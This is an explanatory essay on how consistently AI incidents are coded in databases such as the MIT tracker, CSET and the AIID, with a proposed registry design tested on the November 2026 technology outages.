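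Reported cases can be compared from year to year even if most cases go unreported, provided that the share reported stays about the same. If journalists cover 1 per cent of cases in the first year and 2 per cent in the second, perhaps because a lawsuit has drawn attention to the subject, reported cases will double even if the actual number stays the same.

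## How consistently are AI incidents coded?

Few researchers have tested whether two coders give an AI incident the same codes. The tests are small, and their agreement scores range from 0.31 to 1.00. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the coders had to judge and how much evidence they had, so a high score for one variable is poor evidence that coders will agree on another.

### MIT's ten incidents

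The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with human reviewers. The study covered ten incidents, with at least one from each of the tracker's seven domains of risk. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports and coded them separately. They worked from the same instructions as the models and had to ignore anything else they knew about the incidents.

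The reviewers rated the severity of each incident for ten types of harm and assigned it one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels. Because these codes have an order, the researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two codes are close. Weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for risk level. The reviewers also coded each incident's cause, domain and subdomain, and the researchers mainly counted exact matches for these.

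The severity score may understate how well the reviewers agreed. Few incidents cause more than two or three of the ten types of harm, so most of the 100 severity ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale, and kappa tends to be low when one code is much more common than the others. Ten incidents are also too few to measure agreement precisely. For risk level, domain and subdomain, one changed code moves the share of exact matches by ten percentage points.

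The reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a code for each rating, which served as the answer key. On severity, cause and domain, several models matched the key at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. On EU risk level, four of the eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The models may have confused risk level with the severity of the harm. The EU AI Act bases risk level mostly on what a system is for, so a chatbot can contribute to a death without being "high-risk".

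The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially where their codes differed from the key, and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification alone and then all five together on the same ten incidents. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every taxonomy.

### Why matching two people does not show accuracy

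The pilot compared the models' agreement with the consensus to the reviewers' agreement with each other. The researchers concluded from this that the models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", but that baseline is easier to match than it seems.

Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68 per cent of incidents (0.8 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.2 × 0.2 when both are wrong). If they always find the right answer when they discuss a case, a model that matches their consensus 68 per cent of the time would meet the human baseline, even though it is wrong about 32 per cent of incidents and each reviewer is wrong about only 20 per cent.

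The bar for severity was especially low. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that cleared it most decisively, yet it was the least consistent of the eight. Across three runs on the same incident, it gave the same code only 69 per cent of the time, averaged over the five taxonomies, compared with 94 per cent for Opus 4.6. The consensus codes may also be wrong, because two people who disagreed this much might have settled on different answers on another day, as might a different pair.

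The pilot also tested the new instructions on the incidents that had prompted them, so some of the improvement may have been luck. Suppose a set of instructions leads a model to the right code 60 per cent of the time. The model then has about a 17 per cent chance of coding at least eight out of ten incidents correctly. If researchers try six equally good sets, the chance that at least one set produces eight or more correct codes is about 67 per cent. That figure assumes that the results for each set are independent. In the pilot they weren't, because every set was tested on the same ten incidents, so the effect was probably smaller.

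*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) has the same weakness, though its sample is ten times as large. Its researchers used a language model to identify the work tasks, such as writing a report, that each incident involved. Two researchers coded 100 incidents and agreed with a kappa of 0.89, and the model's kappa with their consensus was 0.76. They then required the worker's sector to match as well as the task, reran the model on the same 100 incidents, and got 0.97. A single sensible rule is less likely to fit the sample by accident than five clarifications tested on ten incidents, but the 0.97 still doesn't measure agreement on new incidents.

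MIT's researchers plan a larger study and will set aside some human-coded incidents to check the tracker as they update it. Until then, the best evidence about its errors may be an informal check of an earlier version. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025), who developed the tool, estimated from spot-checks that its severity rating was one or two points away from a person's in about 20 per cent of incidents. A few ratings were much further off, in some cases because the news reports were thin or inconsistent. Mylius does not give the number of incidents checked. On the tracker's current five-level scale, two points is half the distance from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

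The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates 13 types of harm. The pilot did not cover the three new ones, which are psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. The lowest rating for each type, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a reader can't distinguish a trivial injury from an injury that no journalist mentioned.

### Larger tests of language models

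*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) may report the highest score for a model on a sample it had not been tuned to. The study used a codebook written in advance and had Claude Opus 5.5 code 1,901 incidents, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a second coder. On 100 incidents, Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.92 with a human coder. This is encouraging, and Opus 5.5 is much newer than the models in the MIT pilot. But the score covers all the labels together, from the type of risk to who suffered the harm, so agreement on the harder ones may be weaker. The comparison also uses one person's codes as the standard.

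The accuracy of incident coding can vary widely between categories, and a single average hides this variation. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten most important risks in applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three language models sort thousands of security incidents into 20 risk categories by vote, then checked samples by hand. The models were right 93 per cent of the time when they labelled an incident as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. They were right only 13 per cent of the time when they chose weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings (numerical representations of text), so a study of that category based on the uncorrected labels would mostly cover incidents that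 belong elsewhere.

All 323 hand checks on individual labels used entries from software security databases, and none covered the 342 AIAAIC incidents, which are written like news reports and most resemble those in the AIID.

Lambros and Wilson also tried the same taxonomy on 46 incidents that a separate OWASP group had collected, and reproduced only 26 per cent of the group's labels. They call this "corroboration, not proof", which is generous for a test in which three-quarters of the labels did not match. With 20 categories, 26 per cent is probably better than guessing. The result doesn't show which side was wrong, but it does show that the labels would have been very different if the other group had done the coding. (The study's kappa of 0.20 is for something else, the match between experts' ranking of the risks and a ranking based on incidents.)

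### CSET's two annotators

CSET coded nearly 300 AIID incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when the project ended. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators coded each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the codes, and the project checked a random selection before publication. Having two independent codes for every variable on every incident is close to ideal for measuring agreement.

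CSET does not appear to have published a score for agreement between annotators. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which a designer of the CSET taxonomy co-wrote, reports only that better definitions, examples and procedures can reduce variation between annotators but not remove it. It attributes part of the remaining variation to annotators' different cultural and personal experiences. That is plausible for a question such as whether an image was demeaning, but less plausible for whether the system was in use at the time. Agreement scores for each variable would show how much of the variation this explains.

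An outsider may be able to calculate how often annotators agreed. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3* pages define separate taxonomies for individual annotators, with the same fields in each. If the database still holds each annotator's codes, anyone could match them by incident number and calculate kappa for each field. They would first need to find out whether annotators changed their codes after the peer review, because codes changed after discussion are not independent.

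Some of the disagreements would come from errors in the codebook. One field records whether developers or researchers tested the system in "operational conditions", meaning conditions close to real use. Its definition lists both "yes" and "no" as the correct answer for a test in controlled conditions, probably because someone copied the "yes" rule from the previous field, which is about controlled tests. Two careful annotators could follow this definition and give opposite answers. Calculating a kappa for the field would have exposed the mistake quickly.

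### Scores between people

The best published test of human coders uses AI incidents involving children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 such incidents, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. Two team members coded the incidents independently, and the team measured agreement on a random 150 before the two discussed their differences. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the "failure mode", or what went wrong. By Krippendorff's convention, scores between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and the paper treats its findings on failure modes as provisional.

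The coders disagreed most when separating violations of "contextual norms" from failures to follow rules. For example, a Snapchat chatbot violated contextual norms by discussing unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, while Amazon failed to follow rules when it kept recordings of children's voices after parents had asked for their deletion. These two failure modes account for 625 of the 1,331 incidents, or 47 per cent, and the coders' disagreement makes any claim about which is more common unreliable.

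The study's main finding is less vulnerable to these disagreements. Jiao and colleagues put both failure modes in one broad group, for failures in how people deploy and govern AI systems. Improper use and malicious use, which the coders also confused with each other, share another group. If the coders mostly disagreed within groups, the totals for each group would hardly change. Together the two groups contain 81 per cent of the incidents, while faults in the model itself account for 15 per cent.

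People agree more when they have better evidence. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious failures of AI services at Microsoft in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* and reported a kappa of 0.89 for the root cause, based on 31 incidents. These engineers had internal logs and the reviews that staff write after each failure, while Jiao and colleagues relied mostly on public reports. The engineers' task was also easier because they had only four categories and, when an incident had several causes, chose the one that came first in the incident summary. That rule makes agreement likely whether or not the first cause was the most important, so better records may explain only part of the high score.

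The only perfect agreement score, a kappa of 1.00, is the least informative. It comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj 2026), in which Bajaj sorted 50 AI system failures into six classes and asked one other person to code 20 of them without seeing the original codes. The two agreed on all 20. The second coder was an engineer at Meta whose paper on AI failures Bajaj cites, and Bajaj discloses this connection.

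The design matters more than the connection. Two coders who agree on 86 per cent of incidents in the long run will still agree on every incident in a sample of 20 about 5 per cent of the time. The second coder also worked from incident descriptions in Bajaj's dataset, and at least one, of an error by a Waymo car, named the cause. Such a description removes much of the difficulty of coding an incident, which is working out the cause from several conflicting articles.

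### Which codes are hardest to agree on

These studies do not allow an exact ranking, because they used different categories, samples and statistics. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, which covers 100 incidents from CSET's earlier coding, shows how often coders chose "unclear". This code shows where news reports lack enough information. It does not indicate disagreement, since both coders may agree that the evidence is too thin.

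| Variable | Agreement between two people | "Unclear" among CSET's 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Date and country | No published score | Not listed |
| Type of harm | Alpha 0.73 (150 incidents) | Not listed |
| Cause | Alpha 0.67 (150 incidents) | 22 |
| Intent | No separate score | 24 |
| Whether harm occurred | Kappa 0.58 (150 incidents) | 44 |
| Severity | Weighted kappa 0.31 (10 incidents) | 16 |

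Date and country are probably the easiest fields to code consistently, but only once the codebook defines them. The date could be when the harm began, when a journalist reported it or when the database added it. *Whose Risks Count?* uses the date the harm began if the records give it, and otherwise the date the database added it. Jiao and colleagues take whatever date the source database gives, which is a full date for the OECD's monitor and only a year for the AIID. CSET's later codebook uses the earliest occurrence and has a field for marking the date as an estimate.

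CSET's first coders entered locations as free text. Their most common answers include "Global" (27 incidents), "United States" (6) and "Palo Alto, CA" (2). A search for "United States" would miss the Palo Alto incidents. The later edition has separate fields for city, state and a two-letter country code.

The type of harm is harder to code because one incident can fit several types. In one of Jiao and colleagues' cases, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The harm to the child could reasonably be coded as psychological, but they code it as physical because their rule is to code the reported outcome. In another case, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues code this as a loss of autonomy because nobody was injured. Both decisions are defensible, but a coder without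 these rules could easily have chosen differently.

Coders also have trouble telling whether harm occurred. CSET's coders marked 41 of the 100 incidents as harm and 15 as near misses, and could not tell for the other 44. Jiao and colleagues' coders flagged incidents when reports could not confirm that the harm had fully happened, but their kappa for this flag was only 0.58. This is a serious problem for counts, because the OECD uses much the same distinction to separate incidents from hazards. If careful coders often disagree about it, some of the difference between two databases' totals will come from coding alone.

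Severity has the lowest score, though that score is based on only ten incidents. This may be partly because severity scales combine several judgements. In CSET's early scale, "severe" covered incidents that gravely injured or killed a small number of people, or almost did, as well as serious disruption to a region's politics or finances. A coder had to weigh a near-fatal crash against a disrupted election. The later edition has separate fields for the number of people killed and the number injured, which articles are much more likely to include, though a lost limb and a scraped elbow each still count as one injury.

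For intent, CSET's coders chose "accident" for 72 incidents, "deliberate or expected" for 4 and "unclear" for 24. The MIT pilot scored intent together with two other questions in one taxonomy, and every model comfortably matched the reviewers on the combined score. That score may overstate how easy intent is to code, because one of the other questions is whether the harm came before or after the system's release. That question is easy, since nearly all incidents in a database of real-world harm come after release.

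Cause is hard to code because the coder has to judge whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, and *Lessons for Editors* points out that the answer may be impossible to know. Coders using the AIID's GMF taxonomy of technical failures record passages from the reports and their own reasoning beside each code. A critic can then see whether two coders read the same evidence differently or had different evidence, though these notes can't replace a missing engineering log. The taxonomy is of little use for a deepfake scam in which the software worked as the scammer wanted.

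### Four sets of codes for one death

The AI Incident Database's (AIID) editors do not expect everyone to classify an incident the same way, and they leave each taxonomy to the people who contributed it. In *Incident 4*, for example, an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The record has 25 reports and codes from four taxonomies, including two editions of CSET's.

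Having several taxonomies is useful because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, some classify what harm occurred and others classify why it occurred. A policymaker counting road deaths and an engineer looking for perception failures need different codes, and a compromise would help neither.

Coders using different taxonomies can also reasonably give different answers to what looks like the same question, such as whether an incident involved AI harm. CSET counts something as AI harm only if it can link the harm directly to an AI system's behaviour and to someone or something that suffered it. Organisations with other definitions may disagree about whether an incident qualifies, but readers can see why if each organisation publishes its definition.

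This defence does not apply when two people use the same definition and get different answers. If one CSET annotator codes an injury as present and the other codes it as absent, one of them has made a mistake, the reports conflict, or the definition is unclear. Adding another taxonomy would not fix any of these problems. For intangible harms, such as damage to democratic norms, two people may understand the definition and still disagree in good faith. Readers can see that disagreement only if the database publishes both codes.

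The choice of definition can change a ranking even when coders make no mistakes. Among the AIID incidents that CSET's annotators coded, 35 were in arts, entertainment and recreation and 28 in transportation and storage. When CSET counted only those that met its own definition of AI harm, rather than all that met the AIID's definition of an incident, transportation ranked higher, with 21 incidents to entertainment's 19.

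## Which of Seshat's methods would work for AI incidents?

Nobody appears to have proposed using Seshat's methods for AI incidents. Editors of incident databases have looked mainly to safety engineering. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the aviation and nuclear power industries inspired the AI Incident Database (AIID). CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* draws on healthcare, transport and cybersecurity, and warns that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

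The registry proposed below is a new combination of Seshat's methods and rules from a few other databases, and nobody has tested it. Its rules are suggestions, not descriptions of any organisation's current practice.

### Why incidents are harder to code than empires

Seshat's researchers chose their regions before they knew what they would find there, but incident editors record whatever comes to their attention. The AIID's makers have long known that this leaves gaps. They acknowledged in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* that the database was missing many incidents that met its criteria.

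The sources for AI incidents are also worse than Seshat's, because a company whose product has hurt someone has a strong incentive to blame the user. A historian of Central Asia has little such incentive when reporting that the Kushans had canals. Journalists can only partly correct for this, because they often depend on the same company for the facts.

Those facts can change within days. Edgell, Lachapelle and Maerz describe a similar problem in *Achieving Transparency, Traceability, and Readability with Human-Coded Data*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they coded every quarter whether governments were violating democratic standards, when people often disputed basic facts. They consider independent double coding hard to combine with coding in near real time because it takes so much time. An incident database could publish one person's codes quickly, as provisional, and have a second person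 code a sample later.

Finally, a record of AI incidents raises legal and privacy problems that a record of the Kushan Empire does not. Living people and companies can sue over a false accusation, and in many countries repeating somebody else's can also be defamatory. Victims, especially children, have a right to privacy. McGregor adds that companies are reluctant to write down what went wrong because a court may order them to give the document to people suing them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and the result was expected to affect about 2,000 other lawsuits. Even with a good public codebook, the best evidence about many AI incidents will therefore stay inside companies.

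McGregor suggests that governments begin with AI security incidents, since they have well-established ways to share information about software vulnerabilities. That is probably the easiest place to start, but it would leave out unfair credit scores and most other harms that don't involve an attacker.

### A code, a tag and a quotation

The easiest of Seshat's methods to adopt is recording the code and the confidence tag separately. Without a separate tag, an editor with one unconfirmed report of an injury might omit the injury, state it as fact, or put "allegedly" in the title, where a statistician can't easily use it. With two columns, the editor can enter "injury" in one and mark it as uncertain in the other, and analysts can decide whether to count it.

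Seshat's tags describe only how sure the coder is. A coder may be certain that a company denied something without knowing whether the denial is true. The proposed registry would add a third column for the basis of the code, such as a victim's allegation, a company's admission or a court's finding. Coders would have to make one more judgement per code, and they would need strict rules for it, because Seshat's "inferred" tag covers everything from near-certainty to a guess.

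Giving a source for every code lets outsiders check it, but Edgell and colleagues also ask for a justification of each code. The justification matters as much as the quotation. For religion in early Susiana, Seshat's coders supplied a quotation about the invention of writing, and they would have struggled to write a sentence explaining its relevance.

Web pages also disappear. Edgell and colleagues did not archive their online sources as they went, and later had to hire a team to make permanent copies of 6,423 pages. By then 52 could not be recovered, and others may have changed without anyone noticing. The proposed registry would save a copy of each source on the day of coding. Copyright would usually prevent it from republishing whole articles, but it could publish short quotations with links, as the Agent Incident Registry does.

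The bigger drawback is the labour. The AIID has about 1,460 incidents. If each had 20 codes, and it took five minutes to find a quotation and write a justification for each code, the work would take more than 2,400 hours, or over a year for one full-time coder. The result could also be too long for readers to use. One of the datasets that Edgell and colleagues reviewed, on how countries became democracies, has more than 2,300 pages of case summaries. Another, on autocratic regimes, explains when each regime began and ended but not why the coders classed it as military, personalist or party-led.

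It would be sensible for the proposed registry to limit justifications in the same way, requiring a quotation and a reason for the codes that determine the totals: whether AI was involved, whether harm occurred, how many people it affected, and whether the event is separate from others. Other codes would need only a link. Readers should be able to open the justifications by incident or by variable, as Edgell and colleagues arranged theirs by country and by question. Someone who doubts the injury codes could then read all the justifications for them in one place.

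### Reviewers and dissenters

Naming reviewers gives outsiders somebody to question and gives the reviewers a reason to be careful. Seshat's credits caused trouble in 2019 partly because they often listed an expert for a whole polity, so readers couldn't tell which codes the expert had checked. In the proposed registry, reviewers would sign individual codes, with the date and a list of what they had read. They would also declare any income from the companies involved.

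That last rule would exclude or embarrass many of the people who know most about AI systems. Others might refuse because they fear a lawsuit or harassment. V-Dem keeps its experts anonymous to protect them, and an incident registry could give a reviewer at risk a permanent pseudonym. Outsiders would still see that "Reviewer 14" had approved every code about one company, but they would have to trust the registry about who Reviewer 14 was.

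Recorded dissent would have helped readers of *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), a study based on the AIID. Two of its authors coded the data independently, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged an excellent 0.94. For the category "AI recruitment" it was only 0.43, because one coder put cases where AI had decided to dismiss employees under recruitment and the other put them under supervision. The published results use the first author's codes. Publishing both sets would have let readers check how much this choice changed the results.

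The two coders probably agreed about what had happened to the people involved, but they needed a rule about which category dismissals belong in. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for definitions clear enough to resolve such disputes, and a registry should try clarifying its definitions first. It should keep both codes only when coders who accept the same definition still read the evidence differently.

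Recording dissent makes the totals less precise. If coders agree that 60 incidents caused an injury and disagree about another 12, the total is 60 to 72. Companies might also abuse the system by disputing everything. In the proposed registry, a dissenter would therefore have to name the disputed code, offer an alternative, cite a source and give a reason. Coders would weigh a company's denial as a source, not count it as a second coder's vote.

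### Simple questions

Seshat's practice of splitting a vague concept into concrete questions would help most with severity, on which MIT's two reviewers agreed poorly. In the bear-repellent case at Amazon's warehouse, the numbers in the headlines seem to conflict if the coder has a single box for people harmed. Separate boxes for people treated (54), people in hospital (24) and people in critical condition (1) would let the coder record all three.

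Concrete questions, such as how many people died, also stay usable for longer as AI changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that with a list of AI techniques drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other".

Simple variables leave out much of what people want to know. A registry that recorded only dates, places and casualties would be reliable, but readers would learn little from it about why AI systems fail. The proposed registry would keep causes and intentions in a separate table with agreement scores, and treat findings based on them as provisional, as Jiao and colleagues do. Even simple variables require some judgement. Edgell and colleagues give the example of counting the journalists a government has imprisoned, where a coder must decide whose claims to believe and who counts as a journalist.

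### Looking for incidents and finding none

None of these methods helps with incidents that never reach an editor. If an AI system has no entries, it may be safe, or nobody may have looked. Seshat's researchers can code such gaps as "unknown" only because they first list the polities and then ask the same questions about each, but an incident database has no row for a system until something goes wrong.

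The proposed registry would therefore keep a second table, a search grid. Its editors would fix a list of AI systems and time periods in advance and give every cell one of three codes. Here is an invented example:

| System | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular chatbot | incident found | incident found | searched, none found | incident found |
| Benefit-fraud model | not searched | searched, none found | searched, none found | not searched |
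| Warehouse robot | searched, none found | incident found | not searched | not searched |

An ordinary incident database would omit the benefit-fraud model, and a reader might think that model was the safest of the three. The grid shows that for half the year nobody searched for incidents involving it. An analyst who turned "searched, none found" into "no incident" would still repeat the error behind the retracted *Nature* paper, but the data would record the distinction.

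Editors should choose systems roughly as Seshat chose its regions, so that the list doesn't consist only of famous chatbots. They could pick sectors and countries first, and then one widely used and one obscure system in each. They would have to divide long-lived products into versions, much as Seshat divides long-lived polities into phases.

A "searched, none found" code is only as reliable as the search, so it needs a log of the search terms, sources, languages and date. The editors should repeat the search later, because some incidents surface months afterwards. They could also estimate how many incidents they miss by having two people search separately. Suppose that, across the whole grid, one person finds 40 incidents and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second person found half of the first person's incidents, which suggests that the second person's 30 are about half of all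 incidents, so the total would be about 60. Together the two found 50, so about ten are still missing.

This calculation, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the two searches are independent. They wouldn't be if both people relied on the news, because both would find the prominent incidents and miss the obscure ones. The estimate of 60 would then be too low. It would also leave out any incident that no searchable document describes.

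The grid would be manageable if it stayed small. A list of 100 systems over four quarters has 400 cells, and if two searchers each spent half an hour on every cell, they would need 400 hours a year in total. Searching in ten languages could multiply that several times. The grid would be useless for deepfake scams in which nobody knows what software the scammer used, and for incidents involving systems whose existence isn't public. Those incidents would have to stay in the ordinary list, which analysts should not use to compare how safe different systems are.

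### Seven outages in a week

The technology outages of November 2026 would test most of these rules. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 19 November 2026) describes failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency.

A coder recording the interruptions to the NSA's classified internal network first has to decide whether they were one event or seven. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress they were "separate service outages". Senator Chuck Schumer called the timing "too coincidental" and wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account.

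The proposed registry would open a separate record for each outage unless a source identified a shared cause, and would give all seven a common cluster number. Schumer's doubt would go into the cluster's notes and would not count as a dissenting code, because Schumer offered no alternative cause. If investigators later found a shared cause, the editors could merge the records. Kumar and colleagues have a good rule for this in the Agent Incident Registry, where the old numbers become aliases for the merged record.

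The coder next has to record AI's role. Four codes cover most cases:

- "Direct" means that an AI system's own output or action contributed to the harm.
- "Indirect" means that AI contributed through something people or other systems then did.
- "Denied" means that a party to the event says AI was not involved and no source says that it was.
- "Unknown" means that the sources don't settle the question.

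"Denied" needs its own code because a company's denial is weaker evidence than proof that AI wasn't involved, but more informative than silence. If one source blamed AI and another denied it, the coder would enter both codes. A fifth code, "ruled out", would require a finding by an independent investigator.

| Outage | Stated cause | AI's role | Tag | Source for AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Dormant software defect | denied | confident | Grantham-Philips and colleagues |
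| FAA | Router installation, disputed | unknown | suspected | Grantham-Philips and colleagues |
| United Airlines | Not given | unknown | suspected | Grantham-Philips and colleagues |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | unknown | suspected | Grantham-Philips and colleagues |
| Apple | Internal update | unknown | suspected | Grantham-Philips and colleagues |
| Marriott | "Technical issue" | unknown | suspected | Grantham-Philips and colleagues |
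| NSA | Security patches | indirect | inferred | Grantham-Philips and colleagues |

"Suspected" is used here as in Seshat, to mean that the coder found no answer and a senior colleague should check. The companies and the government denied a cyberattack, but only Microsoft denied that AI played a role. A careless coder could easily record a denial of a cyberattack as a denial that AI was involved. The identical entries in the source column are also a warning that all seven codes depend on one wire story.

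Microsoft denied that "AI / agents" had caused the outage. The tag "confident" means the coder is sure that Microsoft said this, and the basis column would show that the claim comes from the company itself. According to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the company's preliminary report describes a defect from a July update that stayed hidden until traffic surged while nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's server capacity was out of service. A single "cause" field would hold only one of these three conditions, so the registry should allow several.

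The code assigned to the NSA outage depends on a chain of events in which AI helped to find software flaws, people issued patches, and the patches took down the network. ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) reports that the agency first spoke only of "routine maintenance". Clayton then explained that systems had failed to restart after patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Grantham-Philips and colleagues add that AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP.

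The first link has the weakest evidence. Matishak reported on 18 November that nobody yet knew whether AI or a person had found the flaw behind the NSA's patching. The AP report makes AI's involvement likely but does not state that AI found the flaw the NSA was patching. The coder should therefore tag "indirect" as inferred and keep the earlier "unknown" visible.

The proposed registry would keep the record of the NSA outage but leave it out of the main count of AI incidents. Counting it would mean counting every outage that follows a patch for a flaw found by AI, and the total would rise as AI got better at finding flaws. The registry would also keep the six other records, marked as examined but not included, so that outsiders could see what the editors had rejected and why. They could then correct the decision if, for example, JPMorgan later disclosed that an AI system had written the faulty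 code.

Coders should never assign a code based on a headline alone. The headline *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) included the phrase "AI-driven" on 18 November, when Microsoft was denying that AI was the cause and officials were blaming maintenance.

### Eleven or twelve, and which version?

Even the date of the Microsoft outage is uncertain. Kelly (2026) writes in *Microsoft 365 outage* that customers reported problems from 12 November. The AP's report of 19 November gave the date as "late last week", which Grantham-Philips and colleagues changed to 11 November, a Wednesday, in the version from 25 November. Time zones may explain the difference between 11 and 12 November, since a failure late in the evening in America would fall on the next day in Europe. Until someone settles the date, the coder could enter a range of 11 to 12 November, as Seshat's coders do for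 uncertain numbers. The codebook should also specify a single time zone.

The later version has the same headline but adds a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system. A registry that saved only a link might therefore cite an article that had changed since the coder read it. If a registry had defined the cluster as "the outages in the AP report", its count would have risen from seven events to eight because the journalists rewrote their opening paragraph.

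Several outlets carry the same AP reporting. ABC News' article on the NSA and MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) are both wire stories. The proposed registry would record the original publisher of each report, so that ten copies of one AP story would count as one source.

### Four accounts of one router

The FAA outage halted departures across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, after radar and communications became unstable at 17 air traffic control centres. Officials and companies have explained the outage differently.

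*What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reported on 14 November that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had blamed a faulty router. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) quotes Duffy on the same day giving two possibilities, "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment". An FAA page dated 15 November describes the root cause as still under investigation. On 30 November L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing the router, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The next day the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician had forced through the installation of a new router on a flawed fibre optic line.

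An editor who simply overwrote the cause each time would end up with Bedford's version and no trace of the others. In the proposed registry, each code would be a new entry:

| Entry | Date of claim | Cause | Who made the claim | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 Nov | Faulty router | Transportation secretary | Boggs | Replaced by entry 2 |
| 2 | 15 Nov | Unknown | FAA | Hanson | Replaced by entries 3 and 4 |
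| 3 | 30 Nov | Incompatible routers | L3Harris | Hanson | Current, disputed |
| 4 | 1 Dec | Bad installation on a flawed line | Head of the FAA | MPR News | Current, disputed |

If Duffy had in fact offered two possibilities, entry 1 was too definite from the start, and a good coder would record that as the reason for replacing it. Entries 3 and 4 can both be true, since a technician can badly install a router that was also incompatible with its neighbours. But each party has an interest in its own version. L3Harris had been doing the installation, the FAA had hired L3Harris, and the router's maker insists that the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". The record should keep both codes until an independent investigator reports.

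Keeping the old codes would also let anyone calculate, after a few hundred incidents, how often the cause given in the first week is unchanged three months later. If only half were unchanged, readers would know how much to trust this week's entries.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

The table above is a small append-only log, in which editors can add entries but never change or delete them. Ordinary editing keeps records short and lets an editor remove a false accusation within a minute. Many programs keep a history of edits, but whoever runs the database can usually alter that history too.

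A log can use hashes to make such tampering detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changed entry 1 from "faulty router" to "bad installation", its fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in entry 2. A related structure, the Merkle tree, combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. With a million entries, about 20 fingerprints are enough to prove that a particular entry is in the log. For regulated uses of AI, *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) proposes audit records that link into structures like these.

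The people who run the log could still change entry 1 and recompute every later fingerprint. The protection therefore depends on outsiders having a copy of an earlier fingerprint. The proposed registry could send its latest fingerprint to several libraries every week at almost no cost. Outsiders would also need to compare their copies, in case the registry had shown different logs to different people.

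With those precautions, an append-only log can prove that an entry existed by a certain date and hasn't been changed since, which ordinary editing can't. It can't prove that the code was right, that the source was accurate, that the named reviewer read the source, or that the editors entered every incident they heard about. If Seshat had kept such a log in 2019, the critics would not have needed their own screenshots of the vetting credits, but the log would have preserved the wrong credits along with the correct ones.

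### Releases and removals

Researchers also need frozen releases, because even with a perfect log it is awkward to reconstruct an earlier version of the data. The main rule is never to put new data under an old name. Seshat did so six times with Equinox2020. Kumar and colleagues already forbid reusing names this way in the Agent Incident Registry. They review the live version weekly, but number any changes separately from the frozen set and tell users not to substitute one for the other.

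A frozen release of incident records would preserve early mistakes. For example, one made on 14 November would permanently contain the error "faulty router". The proposed registry would mark every record as provisional for its first 90 days and advise analysts to leave provisional records out of trends. Each code would also carry the number of the codebook edition used to assign it, which Seshat's records appear to lack.

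Changes to the codebook can look like changes in the world. Sidhu and colleagues ask how categories can keep up with the technology without constant revisions that make it impossible to compare years. A partial answer is to code the same sample under both the old and new editions of the codebook. Suppose 100 of 200 sampled submissions qualify under the old rules and 125 qualify under the new ones. A rise from 400 incidents to 500 in the year of the change could then come entirely from the new rules.

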